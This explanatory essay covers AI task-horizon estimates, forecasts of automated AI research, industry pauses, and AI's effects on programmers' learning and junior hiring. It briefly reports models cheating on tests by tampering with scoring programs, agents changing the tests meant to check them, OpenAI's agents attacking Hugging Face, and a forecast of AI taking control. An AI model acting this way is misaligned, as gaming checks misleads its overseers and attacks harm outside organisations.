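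Estimates of the task length a model can handle can depend heavily on how cheating is counted. A model cheats on a test when it gets the score without doing the task, for example by finding the answer or tampering with the scoring program. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated. The lowest and highest figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at four months a doubling.

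The right figure depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what the model could do without cheating may reasonably leave out the attempts in which it cheated. But for a company that plans to leave the agent unsupervised, a cheating attempt is a failure, and it is worse than an ordinary error because the work appears to have passed. METR uses software to flag suspicious attempts, then has several people review them before it publishes a time horizon.

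### Cleaner than real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that few of them punish mistakes, that none involve other agents, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, because Kwa and colleagues tested part of the objection by scoring their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as changing conditions and limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. Still, even the messiest tasks had to be scorable by a program.

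Some of the tasks METR added in November depend more on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An agent with a week-long horizon on software tasks may therefore need help within minutes on other work.

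Agents also have much shorter horizons on real tasks at AI companies. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight hours. In Ord's model, each change implies the 50% horizon nearly doubled in seven months, to roughly three or four hours. At that pace, it would take until about 2031 for agents to complete 99% of OpenAI's eight-hour tasks.

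Much of the gap between a horizon of three or four hours and Astra's working week may come from whose working time is measured. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor 40 hours would take a maintainer between two and eight. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the project, the two horizons are roughly consistent. The slower growth is harder to explain this way, although OpenAI's researchers have also been giving their agents more difficult work.

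Naam argues that the gap is too large for such an explanation. By his estimate, agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that projections from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. He relies on one estimate from a general capability index and another from company data, so the exact multiples are doubtful. But an 80% horizon of 16 minutes is also far below the hour or so that Ord's model would predict from OpenAI's 50% horizon. METR measured the same kind of shortfall in Opus 4.5.

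Success rates also vary widely by type of task, which an average doesn't show. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. An engineer who let agents work equally long on all three before checking their work would check the monitoring tasks too often or the other two too rarely.

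Some checks would still be worth their cost even if an agent completed 99% of its eight-hour tasks. By the break-even rule, an $80 check that catches 60% of errors would pay for itself whenever a missed error cost more than about $13,000. A horizon treats all failures alike, so a misspelled label on the shop's checkout page and a leak of its customers' card numbers could each count as one failed task.

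## When do forecasters expect people to leave the loop, and why do they disagree?

Forecasts of when AI will manage without people range from 2027 to 2050 and beyond. They differ partly because forecasters are dating different events. AI could take over coding at an AI company years before it takes over an accountant's job, and either change could be gradual. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that the automation of AI research probably won't be a single recognisable event and has in some sense already begun.

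### Coding

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts the arrival of a milestone it calls the automated coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, meaning he saw an even chance of the milestone arriving by then. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer*.

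A company can reach this milestone and still want engineers. If it produces 100 units of software a month with engineers and agents together, 60 with agents alone and 15 with engineers alone, it would rather lose the engineers than the agents. But keeping the engineers raises its output by two-thirds.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and added new methods. They previously extrapolated METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work because of AI. They subtract 1 from the uplift, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and continue the trend until it reaches the uplift they expect from an automated coder.

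For example, engineers who work three times as fast have a remainder of 2. If the remainder doubles every six months, they reach an uplift of 17 in 18 months and an uplift of 33 in two years. If it doubles every twelve months, they take three and four years. An error in the doubling time therefore changes the forecast more than an error in the target.

People don't seem to extrapolate their own gains this way. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The gain over working without AI therefore grew from 0.3 to 1. If it grew at the same rate for another year, their work would be about 4.3 times as valuable in March 2027, but respondents forecast 2.5. They may expect a slowdown, or they may be bad at imagining exponential growth. METR also has tentative reasons to think the answers are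 too high, and its own staff gave the lowest answers of any group.

### Research, and building a successor

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but companies have reasons to set targets they might miss. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI met its previous target, an automated research intern, within about a year of setting it. However, OpenAI itself defined "intern" and decided when its system met the definition.

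In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather fire its researchers and rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. An AI system that could replace researchers could presumably also write their code, so April's dates for an automated coder are out of date too. The forecasters published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the conclusion.

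In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Unless companies act to slow down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if they had nothing close to it by the end of 2028.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecasts when an AI system will train a more powerful successor with no human involved, a milestone that is more demanding in one respect. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his odds as 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Assuming "by 2027" means by the end of that year, those odds imply that if no such system exists at the start of 2028, there is about a 43% chance of one arriving within twelve months.

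Clark relies mainly on benchmarks. In one internal test at Anthropic, models have to speed up the training of a small language model. Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of 2.9 times in May 2025, and by April 2026 the average was 52 times. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. On another benchmark, which measures how well AI systems fine-tune models, the best systems reached only about half the human score. He also cites SWE-bench scores, which are poor evidence in light of OpenAI's audit.

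Clark argues that most AI research is unglamorous work such as scaling, debugging and adjusting settings, which models already do well. He concedes that no AI system has invented a new paradigm like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and in May he saw only early hints of research creativity in mathematics. That concession was soon outdated, as Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean by late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Still, a computer can't check a choice of research direction the way it can check a Lean proof.

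### All desk work

The forecasts differ most on when AI will be able to do any office job. Lifland and his colleagues give a 35–65% chance that such a system will arrive before 2028, according to Mowshowitz. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) put it at 2047.

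The institute's definition requires AI to outperform the professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so slow progress in one occupation could delay the date by years. The medians also assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the panel considered 80% likely. An expert who shared that estimate and whose median was 2050 would give only about a 40% chance of arrival by 2050.

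Two forecasts of AI doing all desk work are more than twenty years apart, and a difference in definitions can't explain that gap. The institute surveyed its experts in April and May, before METR's November report, so some of them may have changed their minds since. The experts may also expect the world outside AI companies to move slowly. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management expert, spoke of the real world's "enormous inertia" in a Guardian article, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

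Here are the main dates together, along with what people could still be doing if each forecast came true:

| Role that AI would take over | Forecast or target | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code at an AI company | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland), both from April 2026 and since overtaken | Choose what to build, and write code where they still add something |
| Research toward goals that people set | March 2028 (OpenAI's target) | Set priorities and judge the results |
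| AI research as a whole | 2027 (AI Futures Project, November 2026) | Add to the AI's work, and decide whether to continue it |
| Training a more powerful successor | 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 (Clark) | Decide whether to start the training or use the result |
| All mainly non-physical work | 35–65% before 2028 (AI Futures Project); median of 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Physical work, and jobs that customers or the law reserve for people |

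### How earlier forecasts turned out

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Neither happened on time, even at Anthropic, where Claude's share of merged code passed 80% only by May 2026, fourteen months after the prediction. AI's share of code at Google was 75% in April 2026, and it was probably lower still outside the large AI companies.

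Amodei was still closer than someone who expected little change. He also said that programmers would, for now, have to decide what a program should do and how to design it. That part has held up, since engineers whose agents write nearly all their code still supply the goals. His forecast about code did not imply that engineers would be gone by 2026.

Kokotajlo's record goes back to 2021, when he published a blog post on what AI would look like in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it basically right, apart from a few errors. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. AI beat people at the game Diplomacy three years earlier than he had expected, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen. The reviewer was helping with Kokotajlo's next forecast, so he was hardly neutral, but these claims are easy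 to check.

That next forecast was AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level around the middle of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that when the team began writing, the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median. By the time they published, their medians were later than 2027, though they still considered 2027 the most likely year.

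Those two statements are compatible. A forecaster might give an event a 10% chance before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and a smaller chance in each later year. The most likely year is then 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't reach 50% until 2029.

In January 2026, Antena 3 reported that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. By November, he and his colleagues had concluded that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. They were partly judging the scenario on different measures, but this reversal within ten months is also a reason not to treat any of their medians as more precise than a few years.

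Other forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating it. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Even Kokotajlo had given roughly a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one METR reported.

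These misses concern how well AI systems perform or how much faster people work with them. Few forecasts that people would no longer be needed have come due, so there's little evidence of how accurate such forecasts are.

### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

Anthropic's public statement in August 2026 that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast supports the slower forecasts less than it first seemed to, because the private version of its risk report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup factor just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

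METR (2026) had already disputed the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report in a review that spring. It objected that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and that the report overlooked how AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

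METR estimates how fast Anthropic's models are improving with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rose at a fairly steady rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and has risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 shortly before, in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

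The estimate depends on where the old trend ends. In the spring, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reported two calculations by Anthropic. Growth rose by a factor of 1.86 if the break came with the release of Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it came one model later, with Opus 4.6. The second factor is larger because the period after the later break consists mostly of a single large jump to Mythos Preview.

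Other analytical choices also change the estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

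METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it's confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for this. Even if METR is right, the pace it measured is that of people and AI working together. In the reply that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic summarises METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

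### Do the gains build on themselves?

If the superhuman researcher Lifland forecasts was due in mid-2030 at the old pace, doubling the pace would bring it forward to around September 2028. The real calculation is more complicated because his earlier forecast already allowed for some acceleration, but an arrival in 2027 still requires the pace to keep rising.

It would keep rising if better AI sped up research by more than enough to compensate for discoveries becoming harder to make. Imagine five successive doublings in the capability of AI systems, the first of which takes twelve months:

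| Each doubling takes | The fifth takes | All five take |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the one before | 5 months | 40 months |
| The same time | 12 months | 60 months |
| 20% more time than the one before | 25 months | 89 months |

The first doubling is the same in all three cases, so a year of good data could hardly distinguish them, and the disagreement is hard to settle from the trend so far.

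METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because of diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power. After examining Anthropic's data, it found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

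Naam thinks such forecasts are detached from ordinary work. According to his analysis, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. If agents were rapidly improving one another, we should expect to see this in the work they do for their own developers.

That's a serious objection, although four months is a short period and OpenAI's researchers were giving agents harder work. Naam also uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company has published less detail. METR studied only Anthropic and used an index of easily checked tasks, which it acknowledges could exaggerate the acceleration. The two sides therefore rely mainly on different companies and different kinds of task, so both could be right about what they measured. If Anthropic published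 success rates over time on its researchers' real tasks, that would do more to settle the disagreement than another benchmark.

Google's leaders sound closer to METR than to Naam. In October, its co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement, according to therandomarchivist's *2027*. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told investors that he expected recursive self-improvement to bring further acceleration over the next year. Neither gave a measurement, and Pichai had an incentive to predict acceleration because he was speaking to investors.

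### Does faster research mean that people can leave?

Gary Marcus's complaint that a 50% success rate is a low bar is a stronger objection to forecasts that people will leave the loop than to forecasts that research will speed up. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at a task that would take a researcher eight hours. If she needs one hour to check whether it succeeded, and does the task herself when it didn't, she spends an average of five hours instead of eight. The agent makes her 1.6 times as fast, but only because she is there to notice when it fails.

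The share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic comes closer to measuring how far people have stepped back. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. Only two data points have been published, under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through them reaches 51% in February 2027 and 76% in August 2027. But shares of this kind often follow an S-curve, in which the odds grow by the same factor in each period. The odds rose about 35-fold in those six months, from 1:99 to 26:74. Another 35-fold rise would bring the share to 92% by February 2027.

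Both versions concern level 4, where a person still approves the work. Nothing has reached level 5 yet, so there is no trend to extrapolate for work without people. The move from level 4 to level 5 could happen quickly if approval has already become a formality, or take very long if the last few decisions are the difficult ones.

### Will the last human tasks hold back the rest?

By Amdahl's law, the parts of research that AI can't speed up will eventually limit the pace of the whole. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, the pace would double. If people were still needed for only 5% of the work, the limit would be 20 times the old pace. Research could therefore speed up greatly while a few people remained indispensable. Those people would be under great pressure to hurry, since their work would hold up everything else.

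Thomas Kwa of METR looked for such a limit in Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code as before. If an engineer had spent half her time on other work, and each piece of code still needed the same amount of that work, even instant coding could at most have doubled her output. Output rose much more than that, so Kwa concludes that other work can't be a strict bottleneck on the amount of code. A commenter on Kwa's post suggests a less flattering explanation, that teams may now test many more product ideas because testing them takes little effort, but find good ones about as often as before. Kwa's assumptions and conclusion are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree.

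Computing power could become the next constraint. The philosopher Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027, and Help Net Security reports that compute could matter more as other bottlenecks ease. METR found that training compute did not cause the recent acceleration, but that only partly addresses the concern. Compute has kept growing, and progress could slow if companies could no longer afford that growth.

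For now, OpenAI is spending heavily on agents. The top tenth of its researchers each use more than $7,000 of AI processing a day at the prices it charges customers, or about $1.75 million over 250 working days. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a letter the UK's AI Security Institute sent to the prime minister on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's agents would have cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay in September, not counting shares. Each researcher was directing almost six eight-hour days of agent work per day. If the two figures cover roughly the same period, a day of agent work costs about a third of a researcher's daily pay. A person would therefore be cheaper only if an agent achieved less than a third of what a person does in a day.

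The institute warned that AI could speed up AI development markedly in 2027. It also named three things that could slow it down: too little computing power, too little new training data, and AI systems' inability to interpret ambiguous results by themselves. The third is most likely to keep people in research. More chips would let an agent rerun an unclear experiment, but someone still has to decide whether to believe the result.

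### Dates depend on choices too

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but its authors are campaigning for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they succeed, the superhuman researcher will arrive later than forecast, but the delay won't show that they misjudged the technology. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause. People would leave the loop in a very different way if AI systems took control, which he thinks could happen within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz.

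OpenAI's pauses in 2026 give some idea of how much a pause can delay AI development. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, according to the Associated Press, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By late November it had released Astra 6.2. The pauses delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than years, although when progress is twice as fast as before, a one-week delay loses as much progress as a two-week delay once did.

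A pause at one company also does less to delay the industry's first automated researcher, because a rival may build one during the pause. If one company would have an automated researcher in March 2028 and a rival would have one in April, a six-month pause at the first company would delay the industry's first by only a month. This is one reason for companies to coordinate their pauses. When Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express.

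Companies that agreed to slow down would need a way to tell whether the others were doing so. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity improved over time in pretraining, the first stage of training, and has proposed this as a common measure of pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. This measure would miss progress from later stages of training, which have produced much of the recent improvement in agents.

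A company can also keep people involved after it could do without them. OpenAI says that it doesn't yet know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, and that development should depend on people staying in control. If it keeps to that, its researchers could still be approving each new training run in 2029, even if the automated researcher arrives on schedule. A company that was less cautious, or further behind, might let its systems make that decision before they were good enough to.

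## What happens to skills and jobs as the human part shrinks?

Anyone who still approves AI systems' work in 2029 will need to know enough to tell when to reject it. People in such jobs mostly learned by doing the work themselves, and AI is now taking over much of that practice.

### What people learn when AI writes the code

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Trio lets a program do several things at once, and one of the programs was a timer that prints a line every second while other functions run. Half the programmers, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

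People who used the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who didn't averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user scored at about the 23rd percentile of the other group. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The quiz tested conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging. The gap was smallest in code reading and largest in debugging, the skill a reviewer needs when an agent's code fails. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people learn debugging from their own errors. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the median AI user ran into one.

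How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
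| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it check and repair their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. Asking questions may still not protect learning completely, because people chose their own approach, and those who ask questions may learn more with any tool. Without AI, the same twelve might have scored 80%. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores, so whatever helped the top groups was probably thought rather than typing.

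Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant, while Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an agent that edits the code directly. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of tic-tac-toe with a larger board. Half used the agent, and half used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own programs from memory. After that, they all added a reset button and a new way to win, with only the chatbot to help.

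The agent's users built a better game in less time but understood it much less well. On the extension task, they did only slightly better than the chatbot's users, even though they started from better programs. Among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. This comparison is a little unfair, because a student who built a good game without an agent was probably a strong programmer, and the background quiz that Balepur and colleagues used to adjust for this can't fully measure programming skill.

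Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file got 78% of the questions right, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. The first group also knew more to begin with, but still scored below the average chatbot user. Reading an agent's code apparently teaches people less about it than writing it would.

The agent also hid differences in ability. Without it, students who knew more about web programming built better games, but with it, everyone did well. A manager who judges junior engineers by their finished work would have trouble telling which of them could review another person's work.

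### What an hour of programming can't show

Each experiment took place in a single session, and nobody tested the participants again a month later, so the results don't show how their skills would change over time. A programmer who needed Trio every day might catch up within a week, or she might fall further behind with each new library if she hands the hard parts to AI every time.

More than half of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had at least seven years' experience. They were learning a new library but already knew how to find a bug. Someone who has used agents since her first day at university may never have learned to do that, and a one-hour experiment on experienced people can't show what happens to her. She may instead have become good at things the quizzes didn't test, such as writing specifications or recognising an agent's typical mistakes.

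A proper test would follow two groups of beginners for years, only one of which used AI. It would be almost impossible to run. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even though the session lasted only about an hour.

### Where will the next reviewers come from?

At the online shop, the colleague who reviews payment code spent her first years fixing small faults in it. She learned which shortcuts cause trouble later because she had taken some of them herself. An agent now fixes those faults in minutes, so the shop has little reason to hire a beginner to do it. Bainbridge's irony about plant operators concerned the skills of people already in the job, but it also applies to the supply of people who could ever do it.

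A shortage would take years to appear. Suppose an industry has 1,000 experienced reviewers, 40 retire each year, and a replacement takes five years to train. If companies halve their intake of trainees today, from 40 a year to 20, the number of reviewers stays the same for five years because people already in training replace those who retire. After that, the industry loses 20 reviewers a year, and ten years from now it has 900. Any extra trainees hired then would need another five years of training.

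No single company has much reason to prevent this. If the shop spends five years training a beginner, a competitor can then hire her. Before agents, the shop at least got useful work from her during those years.

Whether the shortage would matter depends on how long human checks remain worthwhile. If AI systems can check payment code better than any person by 2032, having too few trained reviewers won't matter there. The risk is greater in medicine and experimental science, where people should keep checking for longer and training takes longer.

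Companies could also train people deliberately, as airlines do with flight simulators. The shop could give a beginner ten old faults with known solutions and have her fix them without an agent. Some AI products have learning modes, which could make this cheaper. But the shop would be paying for practice that beginners used to get from work it needed done anyway.

### Have skills simply moved up a level?

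Earlier tools made old skills unnecessary without leaving anyone unable to supervise the work. Accounting software took over the sums, and accountants moved on to tax strategy. In the 1950s, FORTRAN, an early programming language, began to translate formulas into machine instructions that people had written by hand. Programmers gradually stopped checking those instructions. Ferris and Bonilla describe the methods that replaced those checks over the following decades: standard test programs, mathematical proofs that a translation was correct, and random testing that compared one translator with another.

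They also point out that the comparison is limited because a translator like FORTRAN's works from an exact program, while a coding agent has to guess what a vague request means and may change the tests that are supposed to check its work. A programmer using FORTRAN would have had to write a ten-minute rule for duplicate payments herself, but an agent can choose the rule, and someone then has to find it.

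Skills can safely move up a level if people can judge the result without the old skill. The operator of the healthcare platform could judge the pages she could try out, but not the backups.

A company could find out which case it is in by planting faults in finished work and testing whether engineers who learned with agents find the same ones as equally experienced engineers who learned without them. If they do, engineers didn't need the old practice. If they miss faults that the other group recognises from having made them, the old practice taught something that the new tools haven't replaced. This comparison gets harder each year because fewer people learn without agents.

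### Are young people already losing their way in?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks for AI's early effects on employment in the records of ADP, an American payroll company. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with.

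From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%.

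The gap came from reduced hiring, as young people in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, and did not appear where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Both findings fit the idea that AI is taking over the tasks that used to justify hiring beginners.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, suspect that remote work is another reason companies hire fewer beginners. As The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame* (2026) explains, beginners need more supervision than experienced staff and learn a lot from working beside them. A company whose staff work from home therefore has less reason to hire beginners. Most jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI can help with, so it is easy to confuse the effects of remote work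 with those of AI.

When Lambert and Schindler analysed AI and remote work separately, a large increase in exposure to either one predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they analysed them together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Lambert and Schindler |
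|---|---|---|
| Data | Payroll records of American companies | 243 million new hires and 407 million job ads in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia |
| Period | 2021 to June 2026, with a smaller sample from 2018 | 2017 to 2025 |
| Who counts as a beginner | People aged 22 to 25 | People in junior roles |
| Main outcome | Number of people employed | Junior share of new hires |
| AI's effect after allowing for remote work | Still clear | Often indistinguishable from zero |

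Both studies find that companies are hiring fewer beginners, but they explain the decline differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted the decline. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the data, or from one study counting young people and the other counting people in junior roles.

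The timing of the initial decline supports Lambert and Schindler's explanation. The economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have started the decline, though it could have prolonged it. The payroll gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. If remote work were the whole explanation, its effect would have had to keep growing long after the pandemic. Deming also argues, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, that remote work turned routine office tasks into work a machine could take over, which would link the two causes.

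A few occupations could help separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. Bank tellers and receptionists are fairly exposed to AI but can't easily work from home, while therapists and lawyers are less exposed and can often work remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that even among jobs people can't do from home, young workers' employment grew more slowly in the more exposed ones. This is evidence that remote work isn't the only cause of the slower growth, although few jobs that can't be done from home are among the most exposed.

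The 19% figure has other weaknesses. Exposed jobs tend to need a degree, and the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 when the researchers adjust for education. That adjustment may remove a different cause, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at what people learn from textbooks. The payroll sample also overrepresents large companies. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the same gap was about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data, and could have been due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the decline.

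An analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported by OPB, found that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not driving the weak labour market. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings for new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent harm to pay or other outcomes in jobs exposed to AI.

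These results conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to, because young people can lose access to particular careers without a spike in unemployment. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%.

The decline in junior hiring matters more for the supply of reviewers than its cause does, because beginners who aren't hired don't learn the job either way. But the cause does affect the remedy. If remote work is to blame, employers could organise office days around training and mentoring, as the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI* suggests. That would do little to bring back junior tasks that agents have taken over.

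### What the remaining work is like

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) summarises three years of research at MIT, based on interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies in fields such as healthcare, insurance and manufacturing. Companies mostly tried to use AI to remove tedious bottlenecks, let one person do work that had needed several specialists, and help beginners learn faster. Workers resisted when AI was aimed at tasks they enjoyed. A programmer who likes solving problems may therefore be unhappy with a job that consists of reading an agent's solutions.

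Armstrong and Shah warn that when one person does a team's work, the company may lose mentoring and trust along with the meetings. People who ask AI for advice ask their colleagues less. When attendance fell at OpenAI's office hours, for example, beginners may have lost a chance to hear experienced colleagues think aloud.

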